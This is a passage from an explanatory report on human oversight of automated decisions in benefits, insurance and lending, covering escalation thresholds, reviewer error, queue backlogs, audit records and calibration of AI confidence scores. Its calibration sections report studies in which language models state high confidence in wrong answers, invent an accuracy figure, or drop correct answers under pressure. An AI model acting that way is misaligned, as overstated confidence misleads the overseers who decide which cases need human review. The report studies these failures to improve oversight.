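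Insurers can use the same numbers in their defense. If clinicians reviewed all 10,000 requests, they would wrongly deny 500, so the software prevents 370 wrongful denials. But if the insurer used to approve most requests without review and sent only 1,000 to clinicians, clinicians would have wrongly denied 50, so the software has added 80. Whether the software reduces wrongful denials therefore depends largely on how many requests clinicians reviewed before it was introduced. In either case, the insurer can truthfully say that a person made every denial.

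Sutter wants insurers to publish approval, denial and overturn rates separately for requests the software sends to review and those it doesn't. TechTarget reports that most insurers do not provide that much detail. Reviewed requests would probably be denied more often regardless of any effect of the routing, because they include the doubtful ones. To measure that effect, an insurer could have clinicians decide a random sample of the requests its software would approve, without telling them which ones those were.

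Insurers also argue that automation is faster. Sutter's own firm has worked with a national insurer to automate prior authorizations for radiology. Answers come back within an hour, and she reports a 92% success rate but doesn't define success. Patients whose requests go to a clinician wait longer, even if the clinician approves the request. Doctors can add clinical detail to improve the chance of automatic approval, but they don't know which details the software checks for, and the criteria can change.

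Under this design, every wrong decision the software makes alone is a false approval, which the insurer pays for, at least at first. An insurer that wants to save money can tighten the criteria for automatic approval without giving the software the power to deny.

### Records that can reconstruct a decision

A duty to give reasons is hard to meet without good records. US lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit or tell the applicant how to get them, and must generally keep consumer applications for 25 months. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, organisations will have to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, but a complaint about a loan can easily arrive after six months.

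Keeping the file may not be enough to explain a refusal. Suppose software proposes in March to refuse our warehouse household, and a caseworker approves the refusal. In April the agency corrects the overtime rule, and in June the household has its hearing. If staff rerun the file, the software grants the claim. The March log contains only the caseworker's name and a time, so nobody can tell whether the refusal came from the old rule, a misread pay slip or the caseworker's judgment.

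Knight, in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, calls the missing ability *point-in-time reconstructability*: being able to recreate the exact facts, rules and data versions behind a past decision. She writes that most health plans can show that someone looked at a decision, but far fewer can show what that person and the system had in front of them. CureIS Healthcare, a company that sells software to health plans, produced the article, and it gives no figures for this claim. The underlying requirement is sound all the same. For the SNAP claim, the agency would need to keep:

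- the documents as the household sent them, and the figures that the software took from them
- the versions of the rules and the software, and for a language model also the prompt and settings
- the software's answer, its confidence score, the threshold on that day and the reason for any escalation
- what the caseworker saw and opened, what they decided and why

If the agency uses a language model, it has to store the model's answer, since running the model again may produce a different one. Records also help the agency correct faults. If each decision's record includes the version of the overtime rule used, staff can list every household affected by a faulty version and reopen their claims without waiting for appeals.

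Anyone relying on good records still has to assume that the reasons on file are the reviewer's reasons for the decision. If a caseworker clicks "approve" and leaves the software's explanation in place, the record is complete but contains the software's reasoning instead of the caseworker's.

### What a supervisor can ask to see

Insurance regulators in twelve US states began piloting a standard set of questions about AI, called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, in March 2026. Some used the questions in examinations they had already planned, and others sent them as a separate questionnaire. The supplement is not a certification, a rating or a new law, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*. Mondaq's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus* reports that the regulators' association, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), holds that insurance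 laws apply whether people, algorithms or outside vendors make the decisions.

The version 5.0 draft, printed in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), has four optional parts. They cover how many AI systems an insurer uses and for what, how it governs them, the details of its high-risk models, and the data that those models use. For systems that affect consumers directly, it asks:

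- whether there is a human in the loop
- whether the system handles a high volume of transactions
- how the insurer finds and resolves errors
- whether it cut staff when it introduced the system

The draft distinguishes systems that act without human intervention, systems that suggest an answer to a person, and systems that only provide information. An insurer whose software approves requests on its own and recommends denials to a clinician would need to describe both functions, because "a clinician makes every denial" describes only the second. The draft lists triage as an example of claims work, so an examiner can also ask how the software chooses which claims a person sees.

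Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, told the regulators in August that the answer he hears most consistently about governance is that a human is in the loop. He hears this mostly in conversation and has seen little documentation. He suggested that an insurer should be able to show an actual case in which a person challenged or changed the system's result, or stopped the process.

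Version 7.0 moves in that direction. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) says the new version calls for regulators to consider whether reviewers have real authority to reverse a decision, whether they are qualified to evaluate the tool, and whether the insurer can show that review works, for instance through override and escalation rates. Version 7.0 also pairs questions with requests for supporting documents. The working group planned to present it for adoption at a meeting on 14–17 November 2026.

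If clinicians reject 30 of 3,000 recommended denials, the override rate is 1%, which could mean that the recommendations are excellent or that the clinicians hardly read them. An examiner would have to look at the cases to tell which. Insurers' answers are also confidential under the draft, so Sutter's clients would not learn from them how the routing works.

Version 7.0 lets regulators leave out rule-based systems and other fixed formulas. The justification is that regulators already oversee them through *rate filings*, in which insurers submit their prices and the methods behind them. That is reasonable for a pricing formula, but a rate filing is unlikely to reveal a faulty rule for paying claims. The exclusion is optional, and given what happened in Michigan, an examiner might choose not to use it for claims software.

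In September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released a framework for examining AI. It includes examination procedures and lists of documents to request, according to Legal 500's *CSBS Releases AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated Financial Institutions* (2026). A lender can use such a list before it buys or builds a system, since records that the system never kept may be impossible to recover.

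## Setting the threshold for escalation

The SNAP office in the first example escalated every claim that its software scored below 90%, but nothing in the example justified that figure. For decisions that the law lets software make alone, the right threshold depends mainly on what a review costs, how much harm a wrong decision does and how often reviewers are wrong.

### The cost rule

Let *c* be the cost of a caseworker's review, *w* the cost of a wrong automated decision and *p* the estimated chance that the software is right. If the software decides the case, the expected cost of error is (1 − *p*) × *w*. If a caseworker decides it, the cost is *c*. Review is cheaper when *c* is less than (1 − *p*) × *w*, so the office should:

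escalate when *p* < 1 − *c*/*w*

Suppose a wrong decision costs $240 and a review costs $12, which is less than the $30 used earlier for a full decision because the software has already gathered the figures. Then *c*/*w* is 5% and the threshold is 95%. On a claim scored at 97%, the expected cost of error is $7.20, so the software should decide. On a claim scored at 90%, the expected cost is $24, twice the cost of a review, so the software should escalate the claim.

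Engineers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) put separate weights on errors, rejections and correct answers. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave the best rule for when a recognition system should decline to answer, which is called the *reject option*. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule in which the review cost can vary between cases. If a self-employed applicant sends 60 pages of invoices and reviewing the claim costs $48, the threshold for that claim is only 80%.

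If an office lets a language model decide when to escalate, the threshold can depend heavily on which model it uses. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested eight models on tasks such as predicting whether a lender had approved a loan. They told each model how accurate a simple prediction rule was on similar cases, then found the accuracy at which the model escalated half the time. These thresholds, which nobody had chosen, were 56% for one Qwen model and 81% for a larger one from the same family, and 91% for GPT-5-nano and 53% for GPT-5-mini.

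The researchers then told two of the models that an error cost four times as much as a review, which makes 75% the right threshold. The smaller Qwen model followed this threshold in 64% of cases, and in 79% when it could reason at length first. Further training on worked examples raised this to almost 100%, although the model still relied on the accuracy figure in its prompt. An office can avoid this problem by having ordinary software compare the score with the threshold, but the office still has to check whether the score can be trusted.

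### Reviewers make mistakes too

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju give a short proof of the rule, but they define the person's answer as correct, so escalation can never produce an error. Real caseworkers make errors, and leaving those errors out makes review look better than it is.

Let *h* be the chance that the caseworker gets an escalated case wrong, and suppose their errors cost the same as the software's. A review then costs *c* + *h* × *w* in total. It is worth having when this is less than (1 − *p*) × *w*, so the office should:

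escalate when *p* < 1 − *c*/*w* − *h*

If caseworkers get 4% of such cases wrong, the threshold falls from 95% to 91%. On a claim scored at 93%, the software's errors have an expected cost of $16.80, while review costs $12 plus an expected $9.60 for caseworker error. The 95% threshold would have escalated this claim at an expected loss of $4.80.

The same calculation shows when escalation is worth nothing. In the first example, the software would have been wrong on 30% of the 2,000 claims below the threshold, and the caseworkers were wrong on 15%. At $240 an error, each review avoids an expected $36 of harm and costs $12, a gain of $24 per claim or $48,000 in all. If the caseworkers were wrong on 25%, each review would avoid an expected $12 of harm, which equals its cost, and the office would gain nothing.

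Sometimes no case is worth escalating. Software that picks the likelier of two answers has at least an even chance of being right, so no case falls below a threshold of 50% or less. If a review costs $12 and reviewers are never wrong, the threshold is that low when an error costs $24 or less. If an error costs $240, the threshold is that low when reviewers are wrong at least 45% of the time.

### Estimating who is better on each case

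A single value of *h* hides differences between cases. Under the corrected rule, a case is worth escalating only if the caseworker's chance of being right exceeds the software's by more than *c*/*w*, here 5 percentage points.

| Type of claim | Software right | Caseworker right | Caseworker's advantage | Gain or loss from escalating one claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady wages | 98% | 96% | −2 points | −$16.80 |
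| Overtime | 90% | 97% | 7 points | $4.80 |
| Self-employed, invoices missing | 70% | 72% | 2 points | −$7.20 |

A 91% threshold would escalate both the overtime claims and the self-employed ones, but only the overtime claims are worth escalating. The software's confidence is lowest on the self-employed claims because their files lack evidence, and a caseworker would be reading the same files. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes doubt about ambiguous cases like these from doubt about cases unlike anything in the software's training data. An experienced caseworker may do much better than the software on an unfamiliar case, but for an ambiguous one they need to be able to phone the applicant.

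*Learning to defer* methods estimate this comparison from data. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove that when consulting the expert has no cost, deferring whenever the expert is at least as likely as the machine to be right minimizes errors. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) covers cases passed from one model to another, where deferral is justified only if the expected reduction in error exceeds the cost of using the second model.

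In the simplest method, the office compares two estimates for each new claim. One model is trained to decide claims and estimates its chance of being right. A second model, trained on past claims, estimates how likely a caseworker is to match the reference standard, given what is in the file.

Mozannar and Sontag instead train a single system in which "give this to the expert" is one of the possible answers, because a simple model can't be good at everything. In their example, the cases fall into two groups, and the expert is perfect on the larger one. A model trained on all the cases is a compromise that suits neither group, but a model trained together with the deferral rule can fit the smaller group and leave the rest to the expert.

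*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) argues against this for real workplaces. If half the caseworkers are ill, the software must decide cases it was never trained to decide well. That objection seems decisive for a benefit office, which can't send applicants away when staff are absent.

When there are several reviewers, *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) assigns each case to the person or machine most likely to be right. Under this rule, a caseworker who is best at everything gets every escalated claim. Alves and colleagues therefore limit each person's workload and search for the assignment with the lowest total cost of error. In their tests on bank fraud alerts, this reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with other methods. Their method also needs only one person's past decision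 on each case, whereas earlier methods for teams needed everyone's.

The nine fraud analysts in those tests were simulated, as were the 50 in an earlier dataset, *FiFAR* (Alves, 2023). The 8.4% therefore depends on how closely real analysts' mistakes resemble the simulated ones. Human decisions are expensive to collect, and few public datasets contain several people's decisions on the same cases. An office that wants its own estimates faces the same expense. With 100 reviewed claims of one type, a measured accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 3 points, which is large compared with the 5-point advantage a caseworker needs. Estimating accuracy for a few broad types of claim is a more realistic start than estimating it for every claim separately.

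### Separate thresholds for approvals and denials

False approvals and false denials are rarely equally serious. If they were, and the reviewer made no errors, the office in the example could use the same confidence threshold for approvals and refusals. It would approve automatically when the chance that a household qualifies is above 95%, refuse automatically when it is below 5%, and escalate the cases in between.

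Under the earlier figures, a false approval costs $300 and a false denial costs $900. A review still costs $12. If caseworkers were always right, an automatic approval would need 96% confidence (1 − 12/300), and an automatic denial would need 98.7% (1 − 12/900).

Now suppose that caseworkers wrongly refuse 4% of the eligible households they see and wrongly approve 4% of the ineligible ones. Subtracting 4 points from each threshold would be wrong here, because the price of a caseworker's mistake depends on who the applicant is. If *q* is the chance that the household qualifies, a review costs:

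12 + 0.04 × (900 × *q* + 300 × (1 − *q*)) = 24 + 24 × *q* dollars

An automatic approval costs 300 × (1 − *q*), which is less than a review costs when *q* is above 85.2%. An automatic refusal costs 900 × *q*, which is less than a review costs when *q* is below 2.7%. An automatic approval therefore needs about an 85% probability of being correct, and an automatic refusal about 97%.

| Chance that the household qualifies | Software's answer | Cost if software decides | Cost if caseworker decides | Cheaper |
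|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Approve | $30.00 | $45.60 | Software |
| 10% | Refuse | $90.00 | $26.40 | Caseworker |
| 2% | Refuse | $18.00 | $24.48 | Software |

The software's confidence score is 90% for both of the first two households, but only the one it would refuse should go to a caseworker. A single 91% threshold would have escalated both. The approval threshold drops so far, from 96% to 85%, because most households at that level qualify, and a caseworker who errs on one of them will wrongly refuse it, which is the more serious mistake. The insurance patients in the last section faced the same risk when software sent their requests to a clinician.

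Separate thresholds for approval and refusal can help even when wrong approvals and wrong refusals are equally serious. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a threshold for each class because Chow's rule, which uses a single threshold, is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, as they usually do. Where the law requires a person to make every refusal, only the approval threshold needs to be set.

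### How many escalations a team can absorb

A real office has a fixed number of caseworkers, so it can't always buy another review for $12, as the analysis so far has assumed. At $30 an hour, $12 pays for 24 minutes. A caseworker with six hours a day for reviews can do 15, so five caseworkers can do 75 a day, or 1,500 in a month of 20 working days. If the office receives 10,000 claims a month, the team can review at most 15% of them.

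If reviewers clear 1,500 claims a month and the threshold sends them 2,000, the backlog grows by 500 a month. Little's law, a standard result that *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies to review queues, gives the wait as the backlog divided by the rate at which the team clears it. After three months the backlog is 1,500 claims and a newly escalated claim waits about a month, so it misses SNAP's 30-day limit. After six months the wait is two months. *Flow-by-Flow* also shows that capping the reviewers' workload doesn't stop the backlog from growing, because only a limit on what enters the queue can.

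Even below full capacity, claims wait, because they don't arrive evenly. If claims arrive at random and review times vary a good deal, the average wait for a single reviewer is:

average wait = *u* / (1 − *u*) × average review time

where *u* is the share of capacity in use. For one caseworker with 24-minute reviews:

| Share of capacity in use | Escalations per day | Average wait in working hours |
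|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 | 0.4 |
| 80% | 12 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 13.5 | 3.6 |
| 95% | 14.25 | 7.6 |
| 99% | 14.85 | 39.6 |

Increasing escalations from 12 to 13.5 a day adds two hours to the wait, while the smaller increase from 13.5 to 14.85 adds 36 hours. If five caseworkers shared one queue, waits near full capacity would be roughly a fifth as long, but they would rise in the same way.

Uneven review times make waits longer. The general formula multiplies the wait by (1 + *v*²) / 2, where *v* is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) applies this formula to work that people do with AI. The table above uses *v* = 1. If most reviews took ten minutes but a few took days, so that *v* was 2, every wait in the table would be two and a half times as long.

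Bartolucci and Vivo show how a tool that saves time on average can lengthen the queue. In their example, a case takes an hour by hand and an average of 51 minutes with AI. Checking the AI's work usually takes half an hour, but a case occasionally takes much longer because an error slips through and comes back. If a case arrives every two hours on average, cases wait about 33 minutes without AI and 42 minutes with it. AI shortens the wait only when the workload would take up more than about 76% of the team's capacity by hand. An office planning its staffing should therefore record the spread of review times as well as the average, and include the time staff spend repairing mistakes.

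### Lowering the threshold to fit the staff

The SNAP office can do at most 1,500 reviews a month, so it might plan for 1,350, or 90% of that. It could get there by lowering the threshold until the share of cases escalated fits the review budget, as *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) does. Suppose the 91% threshold escalates 2,000 cases and an 86% threshold escalates 1,350.

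At 86%, the next claim in line has a 14% chance of a software error and a 4% chance of a caseworker error, so a review would avoid $24 of expected harm. The office is acting as if a review cost $24, although it pays only $12. The $12 difference is the *shadow price* of the caseworkers' time, the net value of one more review when they have no time left. If the 650 claims between the two thresholds are spread evenly, reviewing them would avoid an average of $18 of harm each, a net gain of $6 per claim or $3,900 a month. The office should hire more caseworkers if it can, which a manager could not tell from the 86% threshold alone.

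U.S. Bank's case shows the risk of limiting checks to what staff can handle. *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, describes how the bank capped the number of alerts its monitoring software raised about suspicious transactions, so that about 30 investigators could manage them. Staff regularly tested alerts just beyond the cut-off, and over one year an average of 50% of the transactions they reviewed led to a report to the authorities. The bank responded by ending the tests in April 2012. Its regulator had warned it several times against limiting its monitoring to suit the size of its staff.

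FinCEN set the penalty at $185 million and later fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000. A limited review budget is not illegal in itself, but the bank's case was worse than most because it also hid the caps. Its tests were still a good idea, and a benefit office could likewise review a sample of claims scored just above its threshold. If the threshold were 86% and far more than 14% of the sampled claims were wrong, the office would know that the threshold was too low.

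### A threshold that responds to backlog and drift

The shadow price changes from day to day. With no queue, one more escalated claim delays nobody, but with a long queue it delays every claim that arrives behind it. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which the threshold follows these changes. Whenever a case arrives, the system checks how many cases the reviewers already have and how reliable the software currently is. It escalates the case if the expected cost of a software error is at least the price of a review plus the cost of the delay to others.

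Their reviewers never make mistakes. Adding the correction for reviewer error, and writing *k* for the delay cost, the rule becomes:

escalate when *p* < 1 − (*c* + *k*)/*w* − *h*

Wang and Rachev prove that *k* never falls as the queue gets longer, so the threshold falls or stays level as the backlog grows. (They put their threshold on the risk of error, so in their paper it rises.) Drift normally pushes the other way. If the software starts making twice as many errors as its scores imply, a claim scored at 95% is right only 90% of the time, and the office should demand a higher score. With the costs used above, the thresholds would be:

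| | Short queue (*k* = $0) | Long queue (*k* = $12) |
|---|---|---|
| Scores are accurate | 91% | 86% |
| Errors have doubled | 95.5% | 93% |

Drift can leave the threshold unchanged or lower it. When the software deteriorates, more cases need review, so the office can expect a longer queue and a higher delay cost, *k*. If drift raised *k* from nothing to $21.60, the threshold would stay at 91%, and if *k* rose further, the threshold would fall. Wang and Rachev rule this out by assuming that drift always raises the cost of errors by at least as much as the cost of delay. That assumption is plausible when the error is a missed cancer, but less so when it is a mistake over a small benefit payment.

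The last theorem limits what any threshold can do. Suppose the agency decides that some claims are too risky for software to decide alone, whatever the backlog. This group has 60 claims a day in normal weeks and 160 in weeks with drift. The team can review 75 a day.

If drift affects 10% of weeks, the average is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 160 = 70 claims a day, which the team can handle. One week of drift still adds 425 claims to the backlog, and the team needs about 28 working days to clear them because it can review only 15 extra claims a day in normal weeks. If drift affects 20% of weeks, the average is 80 claims a day, which exceeds the team's capacity of 75. The queue then grows without limit unless the agency lets the software decide cases that the agency had ruled too risky, and no threshold avoids both problems. Wang and Rachev suggest hiring more reviewers or turning customers away. A benefit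 office can't turn claimants away, but it could also try to detect and repair drift faster.

These are mathematical results, and nobody has shown in a working benefit office that they improve decisions. The model assumes that the office knows all the costs and notices drift at once. The paper's simulation adds little evidence. The moving threshold cut total costs by 55% compared with a fixed one, but under the fixed threshold the five reviewers had an average of only 0.22 cases between them, so they were busy at most 4% of the time. A fixed threshold that sent them more cases would probably have done much better. Responding to drift as well as to backlog reduced costs by a further 3.5%. The paper also gives the reviewers' capacity as 7.5 cases a minute, although five reviewers handling 1.2 cases a minute each would handle only 6.

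### Busy days and quiet days

Suppose two households send in identical pay slips and the software scores both claims at 88%. One claim arrives on a quiet Tuesday, when the threshold is 91%, and a caseworker with a 4% chance of error decides it. The other arrives after a holiday, when the threshold is 86%, and the software decides it with a 12% chance of error. The second household is three times as likely to get a wrong decision because of the date. This is a form of noise that the office has designed into its process. Wang and Rachev present it as sound triage, since they aim to minimise total cost and their model has no term for fairness between applicants.

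Adjusting for drift doesn't create this conflict. When errors have doubled, a claim scored at 95.5% is as likely to be right as one scored at 91% in a normal week. Raising the threshold then keeps the standard the same for everyone, unlike lowering it to clear a backlog.

A fixed threshold doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Households that apply in busy weeks wait longer, and their reviews may be less careful. In the model by Bartolucci and Vivo, reviewers who want to keep the queue moving check fewer cases when time is short. In one of their calculations, when risky cases became more common, the risk of error below which the reviewer skipped a case rose from 11% to 33%. The official threshold would be unchanged, and the records would still show a person deciding every escalated case.

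An office can limit the unfairness by keeping the threshold for refusals fixed and letting only the threshold for approvals fall on busy days. The extra errors would then be false approvals, so no household would lose food aid because it applied on a busy day. If caseworkers could not review all the claims escalated under the refusal threshold alone, the office would need more caseworkers.

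## Checking whether the system knows when it may be wrong

The thresholds in the last section work only if the software is well calibrated. Overconfident software keeps claims that caseworkers should decide, and the escalation figures look normal.

### Comparing stated confidence with results

To test calibration, an office groups the software's recent decisions by stated confidence. Reviewers determine the correct answer for a random sample from each group, and the office compares the software's accuracy in each sample with its stated confidence. Suppose the SNAP office tests a new version of its software this way and finds it overconfident by five percentage points at every level.

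| Stated confidence | Claims a month | Actually right | Wrong decisions | Coverage down to this group | Error rate at that coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 6,000 | 93% | 420 | 60% | 7.0% |
| 95% | 1,000 | 90% | 100 | 70% | 7.4% |
| 92% | 1,000 | 87% | 130 | 80% | 8.1% |
| 85% | 1,000 | 80% | 200 | 90% | 9.4% |
| 70% | 1,000 | 65% | 350 | 100% | 12.0% |

With the earlier costs ($12 for a review, $240 for an error) and caseworkers who get 4% of claims wrong, the office should escalate any claim that the software has less than a 91% chance of getting right. Going by the software's scores, the office escalates the bottom two groups, or 2,000 claims. But the software is also right less than 91% of the time on the claims it scores at 92% and 95%, so the office should escalate 4,000 in total. On the 2,000 claims that the office should have escalated but didn't, the software makes 230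 errors and caseworkers would have made 80. The 150 extra errors cost $36,000 a month and the office saves $24,000 on reviews, so the software's overconfidence costs it $12,000 a month.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in the scores moves the effective threshold by the same amount, here from 91% down to 86%. Once the office has measured the bias, it can correct for it by raising the threshold on stated confidence to 96%. Underconfidence is also a problem, because it leads the office to review cases that aren't worth reviewing.

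Measuring the bias takes many reviews. At 90% accuracy, the standard error with 100 claims from a group is 3 points, so a five-point gap could be luck. With 400 claims, it falls to 1.5 points. Most of the reviews should go to the groups near the threshold, because a difference of a few points in the 70% group wouldn't change who decides those claims.

Three single-number summaries are common, and ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, use all of them:

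- The *calibration gap* is average stated confidence minus accuracy, which is 93% − 88% = 5 points for the software in the table.
- The *expected calibration error* averages the gaps of the separate groups, weighted by size and ignoring their signs, so that overconfidence in one group can't cancel underconfidence in another.
- The *Brier score* averages (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A decision scored at 90% adds 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

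The expected calibration error depends on how the tester groups the confidence scores. Suppose claims scored at 96% are right 91% of the time, and an equal number scored at 91% are right 96% of the time. If the tester puts them all in one group for 90% to 100%, average confidence and accuracy are both 93.5%, so the calculated error is zero. The Brier score needs no groups, but it also improves when software gets more answers right, so a good score doesn't prove good calibration.

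### Plotting error against coverage

The last two columns of the table are points on a *coverage curve*. To draw one, an office sorts its claims from highest to lowest confidence and calculates the software's error rate as the software decides more of them. The curve starts low and rises towards the end if the scores are useful, but would be flat at 12% if they carried no information.

The curve depends only on how the scores rank the claims, so subtracting five points from every score would remove the overconfidence without changing the curve. If the software scored every claim at 88%, its calibration gap would be zero, because it is right on 88% of them, but the office couldn't use the scores to choose which claims to escalate. An office therefore needs to check both the calibration gap and the curve.

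Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, compared four procedures for assessing answers to job interview questions. In each, software based on a language model could advance the candidate, decline to advance them or defer the decision. These are the results on 216 test answers:

| Procedure | Coverage | Decisions that disagreed with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical scores only | 71.3% | 3 of 154 (1.9%) |
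| Evidence, quotation and consistency checks | 85.2% | 7 of 184 (3.8%) |
| Evidence and quotation checks | 90.3% | 8 of 195 (4.1%) |
| Evidence check only | 92.6% | 9 of 200 (4.5%) |

The last procedure makes 46 more decisions than the first and has six more disagreements, a rate of 13% on the additional decisions, as would be expected if the low-coverage procedures left out the harder answers. But these are four different procedures rather than one system at four thresholds, and the difference between three and nine disagreements is small. On an earlier set of 216 answers, the same procedures disagreed with the reference on 6.2% to 13.5% of decisions, roughly three times as often. An office that chose its threshold from one such sample could badly misjudge the disagreement rate in the next.

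The data are also synthetic. A language model wrote the answers, and models from the same family prepared most of the reference judgements, so agreement may partly reflect tendencies the models share.

An improved system can handle more cases without a higher error rate. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports an eight-day randomised trial in which a company replaced its customer support bot. The share of work handled without a person rose from 63.3% to 80.8%, while the share of reviewed conversations with at least one error fell from 25.9% to 9.3%. The new bot had a better trade-off between coverage and error, which an office can't get by changing the threshold on its existing system.

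### Letting a language model choose when to escalate

Some offices may want a language model to decide when to escalate a case. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, whose tests were the source for the last section's thresholds that nobody chose, studied this in two steps. A model first predicted a recorded outcome. It was then shown its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate the case. The four main sets of records covered whether a lender approved a loan, whether crowd workers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, whether hotel guests kept their bookings, and which of two films a viewer rated higher.

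The accuracy at which a model escalated half the time ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. The thresholds over 100% come from a straight line fitted to the results. They mean that, on that line, these two models would escalate more than half of their cases even if they were always right.

The researchers then removed the accuracy figure from each prompt and inferred the accuracy implied by each model's escalation rate. In 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%), the implied accuracy was higher than the real one. This inference assumes that removing the figure did not change the model's general caution, which is hard to verify.

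A model can be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated on particular groups of cases. GPT-5-mini's inferred accuracy averaged 80%, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but it was underconfident by 38 points on one group of loan applications and overconfident by 27 points on one group of comments.

In the tests where an error cost four times as much as a review, two of the models made the cheaper choice this often:

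| What the model had | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Accuracy figure and stated costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Accuracy figure and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Accuracy figure, stated costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen, neither change made much difference alone, but together they added almost 17 points. The exact gains are uncertain because the runs with more reasoning used only 50 scenarios per condition, compared with 250 for the others.

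After fine-tuning (further training on worked examples), the results were also near-perfect on the film ratings, which the training had left out. But without the accuracy figure in the prompt, the small Qwen model's score fell to about 84% on the two sets tested, and to between 48% and 68% when an error cost four times as much as a review. The model had made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from it. Fine-tuning had therefore taught it the cost rule but not how to estimate its own accuracy, which is the harder part for an office.

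The study counts the recorded human decision as correct, so a model that copied a lender's unfair refusals would look accurate, and acting on the model's refusals would look like good judgement.

### Tests of newer models

Stronger models have appeared since, and some are still badly overconfident. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six models 41 questions about invented finance and insurance documents, three times each. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers, with an average of 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right. Claude Fable 5 stated at least 90% confidence in 97 answers, with an average of 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were right. Of the 20 answers it gave with confidence in the 80s, only 13 were right.

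An audit found that the automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong because of their wording, which makes the models look more overconfident than they are. Sánchez sensibly declines to rank the models on the basis of only 41 questions.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, at 0.103. A person who guessed every time and said "25%" would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, although it was among the newest. This is the model that gave identical verdicts on every repeated comparison in Han and Kim's study, so perfect consistency is no evidence of good calibration.

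Good calibration on one task may not carry over to another. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) tested 12 models on chemistry questions. Claude Opus 4.6 again did very well, with average confidence and accuracy both at 83.8%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the joint leader on the multiple-choice questions, gave high confidence almost regardless of whether it was right. None of these tests involved benefit claims, so an office still has to test a model on its own claims.

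### Why confidence can be misplaced

Software can be confidently wrong when a case is unlike those it learned from. Suppose it learned from wage earners that a household far above the monthly income limit is almost certainly ineligible. A fisherman then applies in the month when he receives his whole year's pay of $18,000. Suppose also that the rules spread this pay over twelve months, which makes him eligible. The software counts it all as one month's income and refuses him with 99% confidence. Its confidence score measures how far a case is from the line between approval and refusal, and a case can be far from that line even if it resembles nothing in the training data.

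Missing documents can have a similar effect. If a household leaves out the pay slip that shows overtime, its file may look like one from a household without overtime, and nothing in it would lower the software's score. In the interview study, seven of the nine disagreements with the reference under the evidence check came from answers designed to contain too little evidence. The procedure decided 58 such answers and disagreed with the reference on 12% of them, compared with 1.4% of its other decisions.

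Evidence can also be in the file but hard to find. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents to the folder, accuracy fell for all six models, by 4 to 18 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 85.2% to 67.5%. When the six models stated a confidence for a wrong answer, it was 80% or more in 72% of cases, though a provisional regrading lowers that share to about half. No model declined to answer, but the test didn't reward declining.

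A third cause is deliberate manipulation. A forged pay slip with neat, consistent figures will probably raise the software's confidence, because the score reflects how well the decision fits the file, not whether the file is true. Language models can also be swayed by pressure. *Certainty robustness* (2026) tested this by challenging models' answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to state higher confidence when it was right, but it was extremely susceptible to being told flatly that it was wrong. A claimant's letter that insists on a particular answer might have a similar effect.

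Drift can make confidence scores unreliable even when the software hasn't changed. If the legislature lowers the income limit in July and nobody updates the system, it will still approve households just above the new limit, with the same confidence scores as in June.

### Recalibration, disagreement and forced escalation

The easiest remedy is *recalibration*, which replaces each stated confidence with the accuracy that reviewers found at that level. In the table at the start of this section, 95% becomes 90%. This corrects a consistent bias, but a single correction for all claims would fail for a model like GPT-5-mini, whose confidence was too high on some tasks and too low on others, so an office should check each main type of claim separately.

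Recalibration also can't create distinctions that the scores lack. If an office lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence scores of 90% to 100% to match their actual accuracy of about 83%, all of those answers would fall below a 91% threshold and go to a person. The corrected scores would be accurate but wouldn't help the office choose which of those answers to check, unless small differences between the original scores turned out to predict accuracy. Retraining can go further. *The Illusion of Certainty* describes a training method that brought a small model's calibration close to that of leading models, at least on the questions tested.

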